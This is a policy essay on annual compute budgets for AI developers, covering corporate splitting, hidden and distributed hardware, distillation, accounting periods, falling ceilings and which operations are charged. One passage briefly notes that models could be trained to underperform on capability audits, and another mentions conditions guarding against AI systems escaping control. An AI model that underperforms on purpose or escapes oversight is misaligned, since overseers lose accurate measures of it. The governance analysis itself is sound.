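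Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for traces of AI training in a whole facility's electricity use. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective disguise they tested, it still caught at least 87 percent of runs over a day. In small-scale training, an operator using that disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get the same result. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data, and the method only works at a site that inspectors know about and can meter.

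A budget is harder to apply to a project without an owner. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised" only for training in which many people contribute chips over the internet without central coordination. By mid-2025, start-ups moving in this direction had trained models with about 10 billion weights on chips in different continents. These models were small by frontier standards, and none of the projects was yet fully decentralised. When a company trains one model at ten sites, all the operations count against its budget, but when thousands of volunteers train a model together, there may be no developer whose budget applies, and each volunteer's share is too small to matter. A rule could assign the operations to whoever organises the project, but this would not work for a project with no organiser.

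### Separate companies

If every company has the same budget, a developer can split in a cruder way, by setting up more companies. Under a budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year per company, the example developer can set up one sister company and share its research with it. Together they may use 4 × 10^27 FLOP a year, more than the developer used before the rule. A group of m companies, each with a budget of B, may use m × B.

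Splitting a developer in two doesn't increase its total allowance under the percentage limits described earlier, because 5 percent of each half of a fleet adds up to 5 percent of the whole. But a developer could increase its research allowance by buying a company whose chips mostly serve customers.

The usual remedy is to give a whole corporate group one budget. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) already contains a suitable definition of an affiliate, which covers anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. SB 53 uses this definition to add up revenue, but a budget could use it to add up FLOP, so that a developer would get no extra budget from having a sister company.

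Control is a narrow test, though, because two companies can work closely together without either controlling the other. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) partly addresses this by letting its definition of a developer include several legal entities in formal partnership. The paper says this is meant to stop companies from escaping a rule by developing a model jointly, and that detailed standards would also have to cover crowdsourced projects. The definition would still miss two companies that only kept each other informed, because it requires a formal partnership.

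The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, recommends regulating the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors. It argues that restrictions on named companies soon go out of date because corporate structures change. Companies would have to disclose their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or profit from them. The proposal concerns export controls on AI and draws on the think tank's earlier work on the spyware trade.

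This disclosure would help a regulator apply the control test. But putting all financially linked companies on one budget would go too far. Heim and colleagues note that Anthropic has partnerships with both Amazon and Google. If those ties required a shared budget, Google and Anthropic would have to divide it, although they compete to build the best model. A reasonable compromise might be to combine budgets when one company controls another or they develop models together, and to require reports on looser ties. Even so, two independent companies could each run half of a series of experiments and exchange the results, and neither company's budget would count what it learned from the other.

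### Several states

Counting compute across a corporate group doesn't stop independent new companies from forming. If a dozen researchers leave a laboratory and found their own, they haven't evaded the limit, but the country now has one more budget. A national ceiling solves this. If a state divides a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP a year equally among five developers, each gets 2 × 10^27, and a sixth can get an allowance only if the state takes it from the other five. The state can then monitor company ownership less closely, because no corporate restructuring increases the total.

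A company could still get around its budget by training abroad. It might open a subsidiary in a country that doesn't use its full ceiling, do half of its training there, and bring the results home. If every country has a ceiling and respects it, the world's total remains under control, but this developer uses more compute than its own government allowed. Limiting individual developers therefore requires a worldwide account of each corporate group's compute as well as national ceilings.

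States would also have to agree on whose ceiling an operation counts towards. Suppose one country counts only operations on chips within its borders, while another counts only those run by developers headquartered there. If a company based in the first country trains on chips in the second, neither country counts the run, whereas both would if they swapped rules. Either rule works if every country adopts it. Counting by location is easier to inspect, but counting by headquarters makes it harder to gain allowance by moving the work. Heim and colleagues suggest an arrangement that could support counting by headquarters, in which suppliers report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based.

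Such an agreement would not bind a country that stayed out of it. Heim and colleagues expect some states to court AI companies with light rules, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes. They model a response on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Countries have to meet those standards to get full access to the US banking system, and access to the best AI chips could come with similar conditions. They warn that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners lead in making the chips.

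### Hardware outside the account

A developer or state may also have chips that the regulator doesn't know about. The law can still count the operations on those chips towards the budget, so using them secretly would be a violation. But the regulator can't count operations it has no record of. The solution is to register chips and track them from the factory onwards.

In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) thinks that governments would find it much easier to account for new chips than old ones. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, but some of those already sold may have been smuggled without paperwork. States that expect an agreement may stockpile chips before it begins, and they may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military sites. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to deal with a few uncooperative states, unless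 they already had a lot of hardware.

He also points out that the absolute number of missing chips matters, even if they are a small share. The AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips sounds reassuring. But for every million H100-equivalents, it leaves 15,000 untraced. At 40 percent utilisation, those could perform

1.5 × 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

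in a year. For a developer with a budget of 2 × 10^27, that is less than a tenth extra. Under MIRI's ban on runs above 10^24, it is 190 times the permitted size. How much hidden hardware an agreement can tolerate therefore depends on how strict its limits are, and a generous budget can survive gaps that would wreck a near-total halt.

Any registration scheme also needs a lower limit, or it would cover home computers. MIRI's draft treaty originally set the limit at 16 H100s for any group of chips in one place or on one network. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size delivers about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a fiftieth of the European threshold. One such cluster is little concern, but someone might coordinate very many of them. The treaty forbids this, but MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the original definition made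 the prohibition hard to enforce.

To fix this, the team added a limit on memory. A cluster must now register if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if their combined speed is under the limit on speed. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many separate installations. Such a project would need tens of thousands of installations, with technicians to set up and maintain each one. MIRI argues that someone would reveal the project, especially if the treaty protected and rewarded whistleblowers, and that surprise inspections might lead from one installation to the rest. Because chips would also be tracked, MIRI considers a secret operation of this size highly unlikely to last.

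MIRI is more guarded in another post, *Summary* (2026), which describes a study by MIRI researcher Robi Rahman. He simulated training on dispersed hardware by extrapolating from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. He found that such training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without using hardware that triggers monitoring. The expense would be unattractive but not prohibitive for someone determined to build frontier AI. The two posts are compatible because the more confident one assumes that a treaty is in force with all its safeguards. A rule that only counted FLOP would lack those safeguards. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds forensic accounting to the list of countermeasures, which makes sense because buying that many chips leaves a financial trail.

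Other measures are less attractive. Governments could lower the registration limit again, but Barnett notes that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled evader might be able to disguise it. A budget does not help find hidden chips, and it slightly increases the reward for having them, because a developer that has used up its allowance can get more compute only by cheating.

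### Building on other people's compute

A developer can also use less of its compute budget by starting from someone else's model. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train the model further. Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. In either case, most of the compute behind the result may count against someone else's budget, or against no budget at all.

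Suppose an open model took 10^27 FLOP to train, and a developer with a budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP spends 5 × 10^26 on improving it. The finished model took 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in total, but the developer has used only a quarter of its budget and could do the same with three more models.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how techniques like these affect per-run thresholds. One concern is that rules may ignore fine-tuning. The paper recommends counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because gains in general performance become statistically significant at about that level. A budget avoids this problem without a cut-off, because it can count all of a developer's fine-tuning as it happens.

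Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that building on an existing model can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and recommend that regulators allow for this when they compare a reused model with the threshold. A budget could apply the same factor, so that 2 × 10^26 FLOP of distillation would count as 2 × 10^27 FLOP. But the estimate is weak support for such a large adjustment because, as they acknowledge, the figures for savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

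The alternative is to add upstream compute, the operations that went into the earlier model, to the developer's account. If 100 developers built on the open model in the example and each had to add 10^27 FLOP, their accounts would show 10^29 FLOP for work that somebody did once. The accounts would no longer match any hardware records, and operations that took place elsewhere would use up a national ceiling. It seems better to count upstream compute towards the limit on a single model and leave it out of the budget. The regulator would then compare 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP with T for the improved model, while the developer's account would show only the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that the developer had used.

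That still requires someone to know where a model came from. The original developer may never have published its training compute, and a company that distils a rival's model through an ordinary customer account has a strong incentive to hide it. A government also cannot take back weights that are already in circulation. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and doubts that any state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

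## The accounting period and a ceiling that must move

A developer can also split a run across two accounting periods and draw on both budgets. How much the developer gains depends on the kind of period.

### Calendar year, rolling year and lifetime total

The calendar year is the simplest accounting period. The example developer has a budget B of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, which its whole fleet can use up in about two months. It could start a run in early November, use one year's budget by 31 December and the next year's by the end of February, and finish with a model that took 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2B, in under four months. A developer with twice as many chips could do the same in December and January alone. Neither would exceed the limit in either year, though both would then have to stop all charged work until the following January.

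A rolling twelve-month window prevents this. If c(t) is the compute charged on day t, the rule requires that

c(t) + c(t − 1) + … + c(t − 364) ≤ B for every day t.

The developer that used all of B in November and December can't resume until the following November, when the first of those operations drop out of the window. It can then give the same model another B by the end of December, so the model gets 2B over 14 months instead of four. Seferis and Fist assume a developer will want to finish a model within 18 months, which this schedule allows. A developer that trained at a steady rate would reach 2B after two years and 3B after three.

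A lifetime total covers the whole agreement and never resets. For a five-year agreement, the equivalent of B is 10^28 FLOP, and the developer may use all of it at the beginning. The example fleet could put that total into one run in about 290 days. Its owner would then have no allowance for more than four years and could use that time to lobby for a larger one. All three periods allow the same total over five years but differ in how quickly a developer can put it into one model.

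To stop a model from accumulating compute year after year, the rules need a cumulative limit per model, counting all the compute that has gone into it in any year. The European threshold already counts compute this way. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, training has to stop at that total whether the developer reached it in a week or over several years. The drawback is that regulators need records covering the model's whole history, and a rule for when a heavily modified model becomes a new one. Combining this limit with a rolling window seems best, since together they control the pace of training and the total compute in each model.

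### Saving and borrowing

*AI Cap-and-Trade* recommends letting companies save unused allowances for later years, as pollution trading schemes commonly do. The paper doesn't analyse this feature, because its mathematical model covers a single year.

Saving and borrowing allowance both let a developer use its hardware steadily. If a shipment of chips arrives three months late, a developer that had planned an autumn run would, without saving, lose its unused allowance at the new year. It would also have a reason to use up whatever was left in December on runs of little value. Borrowing helps when a run needs slightly more than the developer has left. Otherwise, the model stays unfinished and its chips stand idle until January.

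The danger in letting developers save budget is that they could spend it in a surge late in the agreement. A developer that uses half its budget in each of the first four years of a five-year agreement starts the fifth with 3B, or 6 × 10^27 FLOP, which the example fleet could spend in under six months. Saved FLOP also become more useful over time because training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, one FLOP saved in the first year and used in the fifth achieves as much as 81 would have in the first. Pollution is therefore a poor guide, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whether a company emits it this year or in four years.

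A regulator could cap the unused compute carried into the next year at, say, a tenth of a year's budget and have it expire after twelve months. Or it could reduce the carried-over amount as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient in a year, 9 × 10^26 FLOP saved this year would become 3 × 10^26 next year.

Borrowing has the advantage of moving compute to an earlier time, when methods are worse. But it brings the next model forward, and it relies on the borrower using less compute later. A company may go bankrupt, a state may withdraw, and anyone who borrows in the last year of an agreement has no later year under it to make up the difference. Borrowers would also press for a higher ceiling. Allowing a small amount of borrowing, with none in the final year, would probably provide most of the benefit. Under a rolling window, every saved or borrowed FLOP raises the twelve-month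 maximum above B, so the amounts would have to stay small.

### Why a fixed ceiling loosens

Better methods raise the value of the whole budget, as well as that of any savings. Researchers measure this with effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods become g times as efficient each year, a fixed budget B is worth

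B × g^t

after t years, measured in the FLOP that the original methods would have needed. To hold effective compute level, the regulator has to lower the ceiling to B / g^t.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has improved by a factor of two to six. A fixed ceiling stops the growth in compute but not the improvement in efficiency.

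Nobody knows g with much precision. The standard reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It starts from a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of weights and the amount of its training data. It assumes that better methods act like extra weights and data that grow exponentially over time, and it estimates the growth rates from models released between 2012 and 2023. The threefold yearly fall in pretraining compute that MIRI's team cites comes from this paper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, including a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

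A newer estimate is about twice as high. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To measure how much capability extra compute adds, they compared models within families that shared a training recipe but differed in size. They attributed the remaining improvement to better methods. Their central estimate is a sixfold improvement a year, but the range runs from 1 to 50 because they had only three suitable families, whose results differed. Two versions of Meta's Llama models gave fourfold and fivefold, and a third gave twentyfold for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

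In the same work, Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models have gained about 0.55 points a year on the scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, they estimate that better methods alone would still add around 0.3 points a year. Under a fixed ceiling, a gain of 0.55 points would therefore take about two years instead of one.

The highest figures are for catch-up, the rate at which developers learn to reproduce an existing capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each of several capability levels. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which a commenter on the post took as a sign that the method was unreliable.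 But the commenter agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and offered a forecast for one model that implied a 13-fold drop within a year. The post's forecast for the coming year is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

Followers can catch up faster than the frontier advances because they can train on a stronger model's outputs and know in advance that the goal is reachable. The rate of frontier progress is the relevant one for a budget that binds the leading developers, while catch-up rates matter more for small developers and operators of hidden clusters, who may soon be able to copy a model that once needed a giant data centre. A worldwide ceiling might also slow catch-up, since there would be fewer new leading models to copy.

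The table shows what an initial ceiling of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year would have to become after three years to keep effective compute constant.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fraction of the first budget | Ceiling in FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1/27 | 7.4 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1/216 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 1/4,096 | 4.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 1/216,000 | 9.3 × 10^21 |

Even at the lowest of these rates, a company's whole allowance for the year would end up below the American threshold for a single model, and at sixfold it would end up below the European one. If the regulator misjudges the rate, the ceiling will be too loose or too strict. If it divides the ceiling by three each year and the true gain is sixfold, effective compute still doubles annually and is eight times higher after three years. If the true gain is twofold, effective compute falls to 30 percent of its starting level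 over the same period. A government that would accept slow growth could cut less. If efficiency triples each year, lowering the ceiling by a third annually lets effective compute double.

The formula also assumes that g is the same at every scale and in every year, and both assumptions are doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older neural networks with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the compute available. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms might amount to only a 20-fold gain, compared with earlier estimates of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. If that holds at larger scales, a falling ceiling would itself reduce g, and the cuts in the table would be too deep. Epoch AI finds the result plausible but notes that it relies on extrapolating across five orders of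 magnitude. Its newsletter also suggests that much of the measured gain came from better data, and gives a best guess for g, including post-training, of tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold.

The rate could also rise. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a laboratory whose AI systems do a growing share of its research, with chips and human staff held constant. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over research tasks fast enough, and the work it does per unit of compute has to grow fast enough. In simulations that drew on the uncertainty in past data, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a budget would create on purpose, so 49 percent may be too high for a developer under a tight one. But it is a reason not to write today's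 g into a treaty for a decade. (Whether budgets slow algorithmic progress itself is a separate question, taken up under research and competition.)

### Ways to move the ceiling

Under a fixed schedule, the agreement would specify the cuts from the start, as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone-depleting substances. Developers could plan their purchases years ahead, and each reduction would not need a new vote. But the schedule would depend on a guess about g, and published guesses differ by more than a factor of ten.

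The alternative is to let a standing body set the numbers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets an executive council, supported by a technical body, change the FLOP limits after the agreement takes effect. The council initially consists of only the United States and China, so that few parties have to agree before a limit can change. Even so, the two rivals may deadlock, and a fixed ceiling keeps loosening while they argue. The default therefore matters a great deal, because deadlock would make the limit tighter if the ceiling fell every year unless the council voted to hold it.

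Besides revising the ceiling, the treaty proposed by MIRI's team would restrict research on new algorithms, and the team expects that inspectors would let monitored runs use only methods that existed before the agreement. These restrictions are meant to hold g near one so that the ceiling doesn't have to move much. They require control over what researchers work on, which is far more intrusive than counting operations.

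A third approach links the ceiling to measured capability. The AI Futures Project wants governments to adjust its proposed compute shares using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues. Auditors would test both internal and released models, partly on private tests that companies couldn't train for. A company might train its models to underperform, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by fine-tuning the models on the relevant tasks and by searching the company's research for signs of such training.

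Measurement corrects for wrong guesses about g, but only after the more capable model exists, and it is noisy. Ho and colleagues tested on artificial data whether their scale could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. Under moderate noise it did so within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average when the pace hadn't changed. A rule that automatically cut every developer's budget at each alarm would make many unjustified cuts. It would be safer to lower the ceiling on a modest schedule by default and convene the council when measured capability jumps.

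Tying the number to the largest training run to date works for reporting thresholds but not for ceilings. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold that instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit a regulator with limited staff. A ceiling tied to the largest run would be circular, because the ceiling itself determines how large a lawful run can be.

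### When the agreement ends

Most proposals for limits on AI treat the limits as temporary, but few describe how they would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that set out conditions for lapsing once its purpose was achieved. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early.

Finke assumes a limit on the compute for training one AI, but the recommendations also apply to a yearly total. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions that must be met before the limit rises. These would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. One candidate condition is that a capable model produces no harmful output even when well-paid testers try to elicit it. If the parties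 couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it isn't tied to whether AI has become safer. Finke adds that developers who expect no renewal would use the last months to prepare. Under a yearly budget, they could hold back savings, stock up on data and buy chips.

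The chips are the largest problem, and a falling ceiling makes it worse. If the example developer's budget stayed at 2 × 10^27 FLOP for five years, the developer could increase its charged compute about sixfold at expiry by moving its whole fleet to training. If the ceiling had fallen by a factor of three each year to keep effective compute constant, the budget would be 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP by then, and the same fleet would allow an increase of about 1,500-fold. If the fleet had also doubled every year to serve customers, the increase would be nearly 50,000-fold. The developer could also train with algorithms that had improved for five years.

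This also affects the notice period. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the parties would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. But a party that leaves already has its data centres. In the four months after its withdrawal took effect, the example fleet could perform 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the original yearly budget.

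Finke would raise the limit in steps instead of removing it at once. If it doubled every six months, a developer facing the 1,500-fold jump would need more than five years to bring its whole fleet back into use. That would give the parties time to stop if a new model proved dangerous, but only while they all stayed in the agreement. The remedies for a sudden exit are the same as for a lapsed inference floor: a ceiling on chips, or the AI Futures Project's proposed mutual threat to destroy compute.

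## Which operations are charged

A budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year could be severe or have no effect, depending on which operations count toward it. Any count would include final pretraining and the post-training that turns the result into a product, and most proposals leave out external inference. The less clear cases are failed and abandoned runs, small experiments, synthetic data, the training of "teacher" models for distillation, and the company's own use of AI agents for research.

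### Narrow and broad counting

A narrow count covers only the operations that produced the model a developer releases. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large AI companies, recommended a version of this that counts only end-to-end training and leaves out discarded branches, the versions of a model that the developer tried and dropped. This makes some sense for a threshold on a single model, because a failed run elsewhere in the company doesn't make the finished model more dangerous.

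Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for counting everything a developer spends on a project, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model reported to have cost under $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that the developer distilled to improve V3. If a rule exempted some stages, a developer could deliberately move as much work as possible into them.

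The first of the seven principles is to count everything, and the next two are exceptions to it. Developers needn't count the compute behind open resources that they got for free from others, or activities that only reduce risks to society. Fourth, developers may use reasonable estimates where they can't get exact figures, such as for the compute behind each answer from another company's closed model. Fifth, they must submit itemised reports that auditors can check, justifying each estimate and exemption. Sixth, regulators should set separate thresholds for compute and for cost, because a developer could stay under either threshold alone by switching between machine-generated data, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute, and data written by people, which is expensive but uses none. Seventh, regulators should revise the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three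 or six months.

Casper and colleagues wrote these principles for rules about individual projects. They accept that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that later contributes to a model.

### How developers divide their compute

The best public figures measure spending rather than operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Of the $5 billion, only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors by September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. It also assumes that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years, and it leaves out whatever Microsoft spent on running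 OpenAI's models in its own products.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about 12 percent.

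Final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips are idle more often during experiments. If OpenAI's final runs used their chips twice as efficiently as its other research did, they would account for 9.6 percent of the spending but about 18 percent of the FLOP. Counting only final runs would still miss most of the computation at all three companies.

Research and development (R&D) also takes more of a developer's compute than the 30 percent assumed for the example developer. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's R&D share seems to be higher. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works out the split from the accounts in the company's October 2026 prospectus. Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent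 on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent went to serving paying customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, customers' share had been as high as 44 percent. Anthropic runs its chips as a single shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

At 66 percent, the example developer would have 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP of charged compute under a broad count, and would have to cut this by about three quarters to meet a budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If final runs made up a tenth of the broad total, a narrow count that covered only those runs would have the developer report 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP for the same year. It could then more than double its final runs before it reached the budget.

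The share of compute used for final training runs may shrink further. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, projects that the leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for synthetic data, 5 to 10 percent for running the AIs that do the research, and about 20 percent for training runs. These figures are guesses, but if they are right, a budget that counted only training runs would leave out about three times as much research compute as it included.

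Developers appear able to sort their own compute by purpose to some extent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures to help the public follow AI development. The company classified 6 percent of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026 as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). At that rate, exempting safety research would reduce the company's charged compute only slightly, unless the exemption led it to relabel other work as safety research.

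### Loopholes in a company's total

A company-wide budget with a broad count closes several of the loopholes that worry Casper and colleagues, because it doesn't matter which model an operation belongs to. R1 and V3 would count against the same budget. If a developer trains five versions of a model and keeps the best, all five count. Basic research counts too, without anyone having to decide which later model it contributed to.

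The exception for open resources is also easier to manage under a budget. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer could publish its own half-finished model and then build on it as a free resource. They suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. A budget doesn't need this rule, because the developer was already charged when it trained the first model.

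In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute, and they found it unclear whether the threshold in Executive Order 14110 covered the two stages together. A budget charges both stages, as it does with fine-tuning, but expansion does save compute, so the developer can do more with its allowance.

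The table lists the main uses of compute, whether a narrow count would include each one, and what a budget's drafters would still have to decide.

| Use | In a narrow count? | Question for the drafters |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining | Yes | Do repeated calculations count? |
| Post-training of the released model | Yes | Is training a model to refuse dangerous requests exempt? |
| Failed and abandoned runs | No | Is there relief for hardware faults? |
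| Small experiments | No | Must the developer list every job? |
| Synthetic data generation | No | Does data made by others count? |
| Training a teacher model | No | What if it predates the budget? |
| AI agents for internal research | No | Which other internal uses count? |
| External inference | No | What if the output becomes training data? |

It seems simpler to charge every failed run and set the budget a little higher. There is a case for exempting runs that crash through no fault of the developer, but the developer may still have learned something from them, and an inspector would struggle to tell an accidental crash from a deliberate one.

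The regulator can take the total computation done on a developer's hardware, subtract the exempt uses that the developer can document, and charge the rest to its budget. The developer then has to itemise only the work it wants to exclude, which is less tedious than listing every small experiment. It also has a reason to keep good records, since any work it can't explain counts against its budget.

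Other loopholes remain. Developers can stockpile teacher models and synthetic data before the budget begins, as they could before a pause. They can also pay people to write data instead of generating it. Casper and colleagues would catch such a project with their separate cost threshold, but someone who wants only to limit compute may not object to this spending.

Estimates need more care under a budget than under a threshold. If a developer's figures are 10 percent too low, the error affects whether a threshold applies only when a model is close to it. Under a budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the same error always gives the developer about 2 × 10^26 FLOP extra, twice the American threshold for a single model. The rules could discourage underestimates by setting default values that err on the high side and letting developers replace them only with measurements.

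A budget for a whole company also requires deciding how much of a large company's computing is AI development, a problem that rules for single models avoid. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products. If a budget covered only DeepMind, Google could move experiments to its advertising division. If it covered all of Google, the rules would need to specify whether training a search-ranking system counts as AI development.

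### Where training ends and inference begins

Once external inference is exempt, the distinction between training and inference matters more than any other. A model that writes training data or works as a research agent performs the same kind of forward passes as one that answers a customer. These uses differ in who requested the output and what happens to it, neither of which can be determined from the computation itself. Reinforcement learning also uses inference for training when it generates rollouts, which are attempts at a problem that are then graded.

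*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes classifying work by its effects. Companies would log every workload with its user, chip type and chip-hours, and for inference they would also record whether the output feeds into training. Any work that improves capabilities would go in the capabilities category, even if it also helped with safety. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define this category precisely, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use the other internal categories to gain much capability.

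In Dean and Larsen's invented example of a company's accounts, 19 percent of compute goes to ordinary customer use. Another 2 percent also serves customers, but the company later trains on the output. Dean and Larsen add this 2 percent to the 64 percent that goes to capabilities research.

Even a small leak of this kind matters under a budget. If the example developer uses 70 percent of its fleet to serve customers, that work takes 8.8 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If it trains on the output of 5 percent of that work, it gets data that took 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP to produce. That compute equals more than a fifth of the developer's yearly budget but isn't charged to it.

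The AI Futures Project would close this route with the two rules that support its inference floor. Companies could not buy AI-generated data, and they could not train on customer data or anything else they retain from external inference.

Both rules have drawbacks. A company could no longer train on records of real use, which show where its product fails, even to fix mundane faults. A ban on buying AI-generated data would not cover AI-written text that anyone can collect from the web. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could mean that Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers or only that it picked up such text online, and an inspector would face the same uncertainty.

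The alternative is to allow such training and charge for it, so that operations lose their exemption when their output enters a training set. This fits a budget well in principle, but it is hard to decide how much to charge. Suppose a developer searches all its customer traffic and keeps the most useful 1 percent. If the rules charge only for what it keeps, the other 99 percent stays exempt, even though the developer had to generate it in order to choose. If they charge for everything it searched, the total is 8.8 × 10^27 FLOP, more than four times the budget, which amounts to a ban. An outright ban is at least easier to understand, and it seems the better place to start.

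Internal agents raise a similar problem. Infobae reported that Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on an internal platform, and that its model Claude took part in over 90 percent of its R&D work. The company's lawyers and accountants presumably use AI too, and the same agent may fix both a billing system and a training script. Charging all internal inference would make it unnecessary to sort these uses. It would be slightly unfair to a company that used a lot of AI for office work, but it would leave fewer ways to hide research.

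Even a perfect boundary wouldn't limit what customers can get from existing models. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually reduce training compute about a hundredfold without losing capability if the model uses 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to answer. They therefore want regulators to account for inference when setting thresholds. If a budget also counted inference, answering customers would draw on the same allowance as research, and a popular product could use up the year's FLOP within months. Most people who want to slow development would probably accept leaving inference uncharged, because the extra compute is needed again for every answer.

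### What counts as one operation

After the drafters agree on the list of uses, they still have to define the unit. Chips can work with numbers of different precision, and most do more operations per second at 8 bits than at 16. In Denain and Wu's calculations, Nvidia's H800 chip peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16 bits and 1.513 × 10^15 at 8 bits, about 53 percent more.

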